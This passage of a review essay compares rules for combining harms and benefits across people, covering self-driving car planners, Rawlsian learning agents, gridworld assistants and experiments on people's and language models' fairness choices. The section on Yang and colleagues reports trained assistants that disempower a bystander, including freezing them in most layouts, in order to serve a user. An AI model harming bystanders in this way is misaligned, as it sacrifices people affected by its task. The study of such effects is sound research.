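Risks are never negative, so no benefits can offset the harms. Geisslinger and colleagues weighted the terms equally in their tests but left the final choice of weights to public debate.

When the average risk and the gaps between people's risks have equal weight, a planner can choose to endanger someone even though this helps nobody. Suppose two road users face risks of 0.1 and 0. The average is 0.05 and the gap is 0.1, for a total of 0.15. If the second person's risk rises to 0.1, the average becomes 0.1 and the gap disappears, so the total falls to 0.1. The planner therefore chooses to endanger the second person, as long as the largest possible harm stays the same. With more road users, adding risk to the single safest one also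 lowers the total. A designer can prevent this by giving the gaps less than half the weight of the average.

Harsanyi's objection about the flight to Chicago applies to the third term. Suppose one path gives a road user a 10% chance of a harm of 0.2, while another gives the same person a one-in-10,000 chance of a harm of 0.9. A second road user is safe either way. With γ at 1, the planner takes the first path because its total cost is 0.23, compared with 0.90 for the second, even though the first carries more than 200 times the risk. Raising γ shrinks the worst-case term, because harms lie between 0 and 1, but γ would have to exceed about 33 before the planner chose the second path.

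Geisslinger and colleagues also describe a responsibility term, which subtracts part of the risk to people who create danger, for instance by breaking traffic rules. They say the planner should never try to raise such a person's risk without any benefit. However, their formula divides the sum of the risks by the number of road users but doesn't divide the responsibility term. With four road users, the risk to someone who bears half the responsibility for it would be weighted by 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4, so endangering them would improve a plan's score. This is probably a slip in the notation, and it didn't affect the tests, which left the term out because the simulated road users couldn't react to the car.

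The tests covered 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a collection of traffic situations for testing motion planners. Some came from recorded traffic, and others were dangerous situations made by hand. Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one that minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. Most risks were close to zero, so they looked at the hundred highest for each group of road users.

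The car's own estimated risk was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. The ethical planner put other road users at much less estimated risk, especially pedestrians and cyclists, though these still faced more risk than the people in the car. In the simulated accidents, however, harm to other road users was similar under both planners, which Geisslinger and colleagues attribute to errors in the risk model and the small number of accidents. The benefit is therefore clearest in the risk estimates, which the ethical planner was designed to minimise.

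The tests don't show which term was responsible for the benefit. A planner that used only the average might have protected cyclists just as well, because a collision harms them so much that they weigh heavily in any average. The Technical University of Munich, where the three researchers work, planned to test the software on the road with a research vehicle called EDGAR (TUM, 2023).

### Risk as the other driver would judge it

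In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) object that Geisslinger and colleagues' planner estimates everyone's risk from the self-driving car's point of view. Suppose the car overtakes a slower one through its blind spot and cuts in. The planner has the car's exact intended path, so it may rate the manoeuvre as safe. The other driver didn't see the self-driving car approach and is less certain where it will go next.

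Their planner calculates two risks for each possible collision, one from each side. It can then minimise any of three costs:

- egoistic: the car's own risk of collision with each other road user, averaged over those road users;
- altruistic: the other road users' risks of collision with the car, averaged in the same way;
- collective: the average of the egoistic and altruistic costs.

The collective cost weights each road user's risk equally, including the car's, so it amounts to the mean rule. The planner balances this cost against following a set route and speed.

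Tolksdorf and colleagues simulated 683 scenarios at T-junctions, in merging traffic and on an American highway. They manually set other drivers' uncertainty about what the self-driving car would do to low, moderate or high, because models of how well drivers can predict such a car are still at an early stage.

Compared with the egoistic planner, the collective planner reduced the risk to each of the other road users by between 8.4% and 22.3%, and raised the car's own risk by between 7.5% and 8.7%. These are percentages of different amounts, so we can't subtract them to get the change in total risk, but the total was equal or lower under the collective planner, as one would expect given that its objective is to lower it. The altruistic planner had the highest total risk. It greatly endangered the car and didn't consistently protect the others much better than the collective planner did.

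Considering others did not slow the car much. At T-junctions, the collective planner covered about 1% less distance than the egoistic one because it tended to let another vehicle pass before turning. The altruistic planner covered 2% to 11% less. In merging traffic, the collective planner travelled slightly further than the egoistic one when the other drivers could predict it well. In one case, it accelerated into a narrow gap when uncertainty was low, but slowed down and joined behind the next vehicle when uncertainty was higher.

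These comparisons change whose risks count, but the planner always averages those risks. A planner using the minimax-harm rule, with the egoistic plan as the baseline, would reject any plan that put the car's passengers at even slightly more risk, however much safer it made everyone else.

### A bonus for raising the lowest level

In *Operationalising Rawlsian Ethics for Fairness in Norm-Learning Agents*, Woodgate, Marshall and Ajmeri (2025) built the maximin-welfare rule into agents that learn by trial and error. Four agents gather berries in a simulated world and can eat them or throw them to one another. An agent's well-being represents the number of days it has left to live, based on its health and the berries it carries.

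In the first world, only tall agents can pick the berries in trees, and only short agents can pick those on the ground. In the second, each agent can pick berries only on its own allotment, and some allotments grow more than others.

The agents, called RAWL·E, have an "ethics module" that compares the lowest well-being in the group before and after each action. If the lowest level has risen, the module adds 0.4 to the acting agent's reward. It can also subtract 0.4, but Woodgate and colleagues give two different conditions for this penalty. In their algorithm, it applies when the lowest level falls. In their account of the experiments, it applies when the agent could have raised the lowest level but chose another action. Only the second version penalises an agent for failing to help a worst-off neighbour whose well-being stays the same.

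The module counts improvements, giving the same bonus for a large one as for a tiny one. Under the algorithm as written, an agent that lowered the minimum in one step and restored it in four smaller ones would gain 1.2 and leave nobody better off.

Woodgate and colleagues ran 2,000 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world and compared RAWL·E with similar learning agents that lacked the module. The Gini index in the table measures inequality and is 0 when everyone has the same amount.

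| Average result | Tall and short, no module | Tall and short, RAWL·E | Allotments, no module | Allotments, RAWL·E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest well-being | 5.81 | 7.69 | 7.18 | 10.82 |
| Total well-being | 35.25 | 37.05 | 51.50 | 59.80 |
| Gini index of well-being | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Fewest berries eaten by any agent | 3.62 | 3.98 | 3.79 | 4.50 |
| Total berries eaten | 16.52 | 16.96 | 18.94 | 20.60 |
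| Length of episode in steps | 38.1 | 40.5 | 47.4 | 48.2 |

The lowest well-being rose by about a third in the first world and by half in the second, and inequality fell in both. RAWL·E agents also developed a stronger habit of throwing berries to neighbours with low well-being when they were healthy themselves. The differences in berries eaten were not statistically significant, and the gains in survival were very small. A thrown berry raises the receiver's well-being as soon as it lands in their bag, so well-being can improve without anyone eating more.

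Protecting the worst-off didn't reduce total well-being here. But the other agents in the comparison were learning to increase their own rewards, not the group's total, so the result doesn't show how much total well-being is given up to protect the worst-off. Measuring that would require comparing the module with one that rewarded any increase in total well-being.

The two groups also differed in their basic rewards. Woodgate and colleagues cut the RAWL·E agents' reward for finding or eating a berry from 1 to 0.8 to avoid giving them more reward overall. Both groups got 0.5 for throwing a berry. Eating was therefore worth twice as much as throwing to the ordinary agents, but only 1.6 times as much to the RAWL·E agents, even before the module had any effect. The penalty for a failed throw was also half as large for RAWL·E agents. Some of their extra generosity may come from these changes,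 and a group with the new rewards but no module would have shown how much.

The reported settings don't account for the agents' deaths. An agent that starts with 5 units of health and loses 0.01 per step would still have 4.5 after 50 steps, even if it never ate.

### Helping one person at another's expense

An assistant that serves only its user gives everyone else a caring coefficient of zero. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) measured the effect on a bystander using "empowerment", the amount of information a person's actions carry about where that person will end up.

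For example, a bystander who picks at random between four moves that lead to four different squares has an empowerment of 2 bits, because knowing the move tells us which square they will reach. If boxes block two of the moves, so that both leave the bystander standing still, their empowerment falls to 1.5 bits. If the assistant freezes the bystander, it falls to zero. Empowerment also falls if every move remains possible but more of them lead to the same place.

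An assistant disempowers a bystander if

(bystander's empowerment with a reference assistant) − (bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant)

is positive. Both figures are expected totals over an episode, with later steps counting for less. The difference is a harm score with the reference assistant as its baseline. In the experiments, the reference assistant acts at random.

Yang and colleagues built Disempower-Grid, a set of small gridworlds with a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and movable boxes. They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each level of the assistant's abilities, and trained assistants either to maximise the user's empowerment or to infer the user's goal and help them reach it. The table shows how often the assistant disempowered the bystander.

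| What the assistant can do | Maximising the user's empowerment | Helping with the user's inferred goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The choice of objective made a statistically significant difference only for the assistants that could move any box. Some of these assistants harmed the bystander by doing nothing. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner, and the assistant left the box in place because moving it would never help the user. An assistant that could only push boxes moved onto the bystander's goal and stayed there.

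The two objectives led to very different results when the assistant could freeze the bystander. Yang and colleagues suggest that the assistant pursuing the user's goal treats the bystander's movements as interference, which freezing removes. The other assistant calculates the user's empowerment as if the bystander moved at random, so it already allows for those movements. The baseline may also contribute, because an assistant that acts at random will sometimes freeze the bystander too. This lowers the bystander's empowerment in the baseline, making it harder for a trained assistant to fall below that baseline.

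These percentages count layouts, so they don't show how much empowerment the bystander loses. They also depend on how the program generates layouts. It puts some boxes around the user and keeps the rest off the bystander's shortest path, so the user tends to start with more to gain and the bystander with more to lose.

Yang and colleagues also tested an assistant that maximises the sum of the user's and bystander's empowerment. They used 110 new layouts in which a person had to collect a key before entering the goal. An assistant that served only the user disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. Maximising the sum raised the bystander's empowerment in 52% of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. It significantly reduced the user's reward and increased the bystander's, though they don't say by how much.

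This compares adding two parties' empowerment with ignoring one of them, so it doesn't test the sum against any other way of including the bystander. A sum still lets the assistant take empowerment from the bystander when the user gains more than the bystander loses, which may be why including the bystander often made no difference. The losses-only formula from Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues would work better if the aim is to help the user without harming anyone else, because it gives no credit for benefiting the bystander at the user's expense.

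Any of these objectives becomes harder to use with several bystanders. Yang and colleagues point out that the assistant would have to know what actions each bystander can take, which may be unrealistic.

### Average discomfort or equal discomfort?

Nikolić, Zuziak and Pournaras (2026), in *The Optimization Trilemma*, do compare different ways of combining harms on the same task. Many agents must each choose one plan from a short list, such as a household's schedule for using electricity. Some plans are more uncomfortable for the agent than others, but the system runs more efficiently if the agents coordinate. Together they minimise

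γ × inefficiency + β × average discomfort + α × unfairness,

where unfairness is the standard deviation of the agents' discomforts, and the three weights add up to 1. With β alone, this is the mean rule. With α alone, only the spread matters.

The agents work without a central planner. They form a tree, and each passes the running sum of discomforts, k, and the running sum of squared discomforts, K, up to the agent above it. For N agents, the unfairness is √(K/N − (k/N)²). If two agents have discomforts of 0.2 and 0.6, then k is 0.8, K is 0.4 and the unfairness is 0.2.

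This method works better with sums than with the minimax-harm rule. When an agent switches plans, the others can update a sum by subtracting its old discomfort and adding the new one. But if the agent with the largest discomfort switches, they can't work out the next-largest from the old maximum, so they would have to exchange more information.

Nikolić and colleagues tried 5,151 ways of weighting efficiency, average discomfort and unfairness on three datasets: 5,600 simulated electricity users, 1,000 bike-sharing users and 1,000 artificial agents. When only efficiency counted, some agents suffered much more discomfort than others. When only average discomfort counted, discomfort was equal, but the agents didn't coordinate. When only unfairness counted, discomfort was much more even than under efficiency alone, and Nikolić and colleagues report that the system kept a significant part of its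 efficiency.

Minimizing average discomfort and spreading it equally therefore don't conflict if every agent can keep its favourite plan. They conflict when efficiency requires some agents to give theirs up, because someone then has to decide whether a few agents should bear the discomfort or all of them should share it.

A low unfairness score can also mean that everybody is equally badly off. In the electricity data, a household's original schedule has a discomfort of 0, and every alternative scores between 0.93 and 0.99. If we round the discomfort of each alternative to 1, unfairness is 0.3 when 90% of households have changed schedule. Making the remaining 10% change too would reduce it to 0, but those households would be worse off and no others would be better off. Putting weight on average discomfort discourages this, but Nikolić and colleagues set that weight to zero in the run where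 they show unfairness falling sharply for the electricity users.

The weights are also hard to interpret. Inefficiency is on a much larger scale than the other two costs, so it would still dominate if a designer chose 0.5 for efficiency and 0.5 for fairness. Nikolić and colleagues found that they could control the trade-off best with weights between 0.9 and 1.

The paper shows most of the trade-offs in charts, so it is hard to tell how much efficiency is lost for a given reduction in unfairness. It also describes the bike data inconsistently. According to the results, discomfort is evenly spread from the start, with little room for improvement, but according to the conclusion, planning for efficiency alone places a disproportionate burden on a small group of cyclists. The electricity data are therefore better evidence that changing the weights affects who bears the discomfort, but the comparison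 there covers only the average and the spread, not the largest discomfort or the number of people who suffer any.

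## Which rule do people follow when they choose for a group?

Instead of arguing for an aggregation rule, a designer could ask people how they would choose. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, did this with a task about drinks. The participant is a hotel manager who can serve only one drink to two guests, and sees how much each guest would enjoy each of four drinks. One set of options looked like this:

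| Drink | The guests' scores | Total | Lower score | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 and 4 | 7 | 3 | Smallest inequality |
| 2 | 5 and 8 | 13 | **5** | Maximin |
| 3 | 4 and 11 | **15** | 4 | Largest total |
| 4 | 12 and 2 | 14 | 2 | Highest single score |

The same drink was usually best under more than one rule, so a single choice revealed little about which rule a person was following. Gates and colleagues therefore gave each participant twenty sets of options and worked out which mixture of the four rules best predicted that person's choices.

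The study had five versions, with 33 to 36 people in each. Maximin best described the choices of 83% of participants in the basic version. When a robot was the manager, the figure was 63%, or 83% if the guests were friends and 71% if they were strangers. These differences weren't statistically significant, so the study found no evidence that people want robots to use a different rule.

In the fifth version, participants imagined being one of the guests without knowing which. Maximin described the choices of only 48% of them, while 27% chose the highest single score and 18% the largest total. When Gates and colleagues fitted one set of weights to everyone's choices together, maximin got 0.52 and the total 0.48, whereas maximin got all the weight in the other four versions. In their explanations, participants also talked less about fairness and more as if they were gambling. One wrote that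 "one of us might as well be very happy". But the five versions did not differ significantly in the overall test, so the shift is only suggestive.

Most of the choices were close, such as 4 and 8 against 5 and 5. With two guests, protecting the worse-off one can leave only one other person worse off. The task therefore can't show what people would do in Harsanyi's example, where a thousand people lose nearly everything so that one can gain 0.01.

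### Two or three drinks

In a second experiment, participants served two or three drinks in a row from the same four options. For the drinks in the table, a manager who applies maximin to each of two rounds serves drink 2 twice, which gives the guests totals of 10 and 16. Serving drink 3 once and drink 4 once gives them 16 and 13, so the lower total rises from 10 to 13.

Participants seemed to think about totals across rounds. When Gates and colleagues added up the rounds, maximin described the choices of 87% of participants over two drinks and 71% over three. When they analysed each round separately, it described only 38% to 62%. The groups were small, though, with 24 and 21 people. The fitted weights also predicted choices over three drinks poorly, with 11% correct compared with 5% for guessing.

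To test whether the arithmetic was the problem, Gates and colleagues showed sixty other people the totals, six options at a time. Maximin then described the choices of 90% of those who saw two-drink totals and 83% of those who saw three-drink totals, and the predictions were far more accurate. People therefore seem to care about how everyone ends up under a plan, even if they find it hard to work out, so a planner that applied maximin one step at a time would not copy them.

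### The sum against the product

Moore, Choi and Levine (2024), in *Intuitions of Compromise*, tested the sum of utilities against their product, the Nash welfare that Ebadian and colleagues maximise. They call the product "contractualist" because economists use it to model the deal that bargainers would agree on. Participants chose the "best compromise" among three health proposals, each affecting three groups of equal size. In one example, a proposal cuts the cost of a medical visit by $1 for the first group and $101 for each of the others, while another cuts it by $51 for every group. The first proposal has the higher sum, 203 to 153, but the second has the higher product, 132,651 to 10,201.

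Moore and colleagues focused on cases where the two rules lead to different choices. They gave some participants only the numbers and showed others charts in which area represented the sum or volume represented the product. Each condition had 102 participants.

| Choices when the rules disagree | Product's proposal | Sum's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers only | 54% | 17% |
| With charts | 67% to 76% | 11% to 18% |

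Participants preferred the product to the sum even when they saw only the chart designed to highlight the sum. Answers from participants who saw only numbers are less reliable. When both rules led to the same proposal, only 42% of these participants chose it, compared with the 33% expected from guessing.

People clearly disliked the proposals selected by the sum, but it is less clear that they favored the product itself. Every outcome in these scenarios was 1, 51 or 101, which allows only ten different proposals, ignoring which group gets what. Leximin ranks all ten in the same order as the product. Moore and colleagues report that people also strongly preferred the product to maximin, but with these numbers the two rules can differ only when maximin leaves a tie. A sum with a moderate penalty for inequality also selected the same proposals as the product.

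A second set of scenarios used random outcomes between 1 and 101, so the rules could disagree. The product ranks (10, 90, 90) above (11, 12, 12), while leximin ranks them the other way. Moore and colleagues again found that people favored the product over the sum. They don't think people were multiplying in their heads, and they leave open how people reached their answers.

The two rules usually agree. Moore and colleagues applied both rules to existing data and found that they disagreed in 1,521 of 98,694 everyday moral dilemmas (about 1.5%) and in 0.7% of cases built from a worldwide survey about self-driving cars.

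### How language models choose

Moore and colleagues also gave the task to language models, the newest being versions of GPT-4 from 2023 and Claude 3 from 2024. When the rules disagreed, GPT-4 chose the product's proposal even more often than people did. But when the rules agreed, it did no better than chance on the first set of scenarios unless the prompt explained how to compare volumes. It could calculate both rules when asked, so it may have matched people's choices without following the same rule.

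Later studies don't repeat this test, and their results differ. In *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025), people favoured giving everyone equal utility much more strongly than GPT-4o and three other models did. The models chose such an allocation only if it was also envy-free, meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025) reports that models allocating resources strongly favoured maximising the total, often producing severe inequality, and that social persuasion easily changed their choices.

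*Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* (2026) seems to show the opposite. All eleven models put justice ahead of the other principles of medical ethics and usually treated justice as equal shares of resources. Equal shares also differ from maximin, because the sickest patients may need more than an equal share.

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared the answers of 150 people with those of language models, including the recent GPT-5.6-Terra. Each played a pirate judging their own share of some treasure. GPT-5.6-Terra gave the same answer as the person it was matched with 61% of the time, while Phi-4, a much smaller model, did so 67% of the time. The models also applied stricter standards of fairness than people did, and almost never accepted a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off. But judging one's own share differs from choosing for others, so the results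 don't show which rule a model would use as a planner. On this evidence, a designer can't assume that a language model will apply any one rule unless told to.

### Pain for one person or for several

So far, the options have all brought benefits. In *Decomposing the neurocomputational mechanisms of deontological moral preferences*, Zoh, Kim and colleagues instead asked 68 people in Seoul to allocate pain, and scanned the brains of most of them. The pain came from a cold-pressor test with water at 4°C. In each trial, the participant chose between a longer test for one person and a shorter test for each of three or four people. The tests lasted from 30 to 180 seconds.

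Suppose the choice is between 120 seconds of suffering for one person and 60 seconds each for four. The minimax-harm rule selects the group, because nobody then suffers for more than 60 seconds. The mean rule selects the one person because the total is 120 seconds instead of 240, and the fewest-harmed rule does so because only one person suffers. Zoh and colleagues describe choosing the group as Rawlsian.

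Participants believed that somebody might really undergo the test, although nobody did. They chose the group 59% of the time, and on average they accepted 68 more seconds of total pain to spare the one person. They were more likely to choose the group as the one person's pain grew, and less likely as the group's size or total pain grew.

This counts against the fewest-harmed rule, which selects the one person every time. It doesn't show whether the people who did choose the one person were counting victims or adding up pain, because those two rules never conflicted in the task. A choice between 180 seconds of pain for one person and 40 seconds each for three would separate them. People minimising the total or the largest harm would choose the group, while people minimising the number of victims would choose the one person. Groups of three or four are also far too small to test Norcross's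 claim about headaches.

Zoh and colleagues' best model of the choices mixes the largest harm with the total, much like one of Cousins's rules. If C is the time for the one person and c the time for each of N people in the group, a participant compares

C + αφ with αc + (1 − α)Nc

and tends to choose the smaller. The weight on the largest harm, α, was 0.95 for the group of participants as a whole. The other number, φ, adjusts for how much extra pain a participant thinks it is acceptable to give one person. It averaged about −10 seconds. With four people at 60 seconds each, the right-hand side is 69, so an average participant would spare the one person once their time exceeded about 79 seconds. The minimax-harm rule would do so above 60, and the mean rule only above 240.

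The high α makes people look more Rawlsian than the 59% figure does. This is partly because φ, which varied widely between participants, can account for a willingness to sacrifice the one person without lowering α. Someone with a φ of −60 would let one person suffer for up to 126 seconds to spare four people 60 seconds each, yet their fitted α could still be 0.95.

Zoh and colleagues' explanation also has two parts. The first is that we find it easier to imagine the feelings of one person than of several, which draws our concern to whoever would suffer most. In the scans, brain regions associated with thinking about other minds responded to how much worse the test would be for the one person than for each member of the group. The second is that people have a sense of how much extra pain somebody could reasonably agree to bear. In regions associated with value, participants with similar values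 of φ responded similarly to the one person's pain. These are correlations, so they don't show that either process caused the choices.

The task also makes the worst-off person the only victim in their option, so participants may have been protecting a lone victim rather than whoever would suffer most. A choice between two people with long tests and eight with short ones would help separate these motives.

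### Are harms different from benefits?

We might expect people to protect the worst-off more when they distribute harms than when they distribute benefits. The person who spends longest in the cold test ends up worse off than before and can ask why they were chosen, whereas the guest who likes a drink least still gets a drink. Zoh and colleagues suggest that people may also think pain is worse when suffered alone, or worry that the person suffering it might be unusually vulnerable.

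If pain is worse alone, or if each extra second hurts more than the last, seconds are a poor measure of harm. Suppose pain grows with the square of time. Then 120 seconds for one person causes as much total pain as 60 seconds each for four people. If the one person faced 130 seconds instead, someone who wanted the least total pain would choose the group to bear it. Participants had tried only 20 seconds of the test, so they had to guess what longer times would feel like.

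The rule people choose can also depend on what the benefit is for. Gates and colleagues describe an experiment by Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) in which participants divided fruit between two people. When the recipients needed the fruit for their health, 82% of participants chose the maximin division. When the recipients differed only in how much they liked the fruit, 28% chose maximin and 35% chose the largest total. Pain seems closer to an unmet need than to a matter of taste, so the health result may be more relevant to choices about harm.

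These results don't establish that people use different rules for harms and benefits. The two tasks used different numbers, and the 83% in the drinks task is a share of people, while the 59% in the pain task is a share of choices. A better test would keep the outcomes the same and change only the baseline. Participants could learn that five people are each due to spend 180 seconds in the cold test, then choose either to cut one person's time to 120 seconds and the others' to zero, or to cut that person's time to zero and the other four's to 60 seconds each. The outcomes match the earlier example, but both options now benefit everyone, so any difference in choices would be due to the baseline.

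### What can preferences prove?

Gates and colleagues say it isn't clear that decision-makers should copy people's intuitions. One difficulty is choosing whose intuitions to copy. They cite a 2006 study by Fehr, Naef and Schmidt, in which students outside economics chose the largest total far less often than economics students had in an earlier experiment. Moore and colleagues surveyed only American adults who had passed a chart-reading test that four in five people failed. A larger and more varied sample would give a better estimate of what people prefer, but what most people prefer could still be wrong.

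Surveys are more useful for checking what philosophers assume about other people. For example, a survey could settle whether most people would rescue Jones, which Bertram doubted. But Norcross argues that several common judgements are inconsistent, and finding that most people hold all of them wouldn't show that they are consistent.

If people who don't know their role in the drinks task care more about the total, that fits Harsanyi's prediction better than Rawls's. But Rawls could reply that a guest who knows there are two roles will treat them as equally likely, and his argument depends on people having no such odds. The participants also had nothing at stake, and they were choosing drinks, not the basic institutions of a society. Gates and colleagues also cite a 1987 experiment in which people behind a veil of ignorance preferred the highest average income with a guaranteed minimum, which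 differs from both men's rules.

These experiments also don't show whether people prefer the maximin-welfare or the minimax-harm version of protecting the worst-off. In both tasks everyone starts at the same level, so the two rules always give the same answer. An experiment that separates them would have to ask participants to choose between a larger loss for someone who has plenty and a smaller loss for someone who has little.

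People's preferences matter if they have to accept a planner's decisions. Someone who expects a household robot to look after whoever is worst off may stop trusting one that maximises the total, even if there are good arguments for doing so. But designers would still have to decide how to ask about those preferences. Most people will be recipients of a planner's choices, and Gates and colleagues' results suggest that people may care more about the total when they imagine being recipients than when they choose for others.
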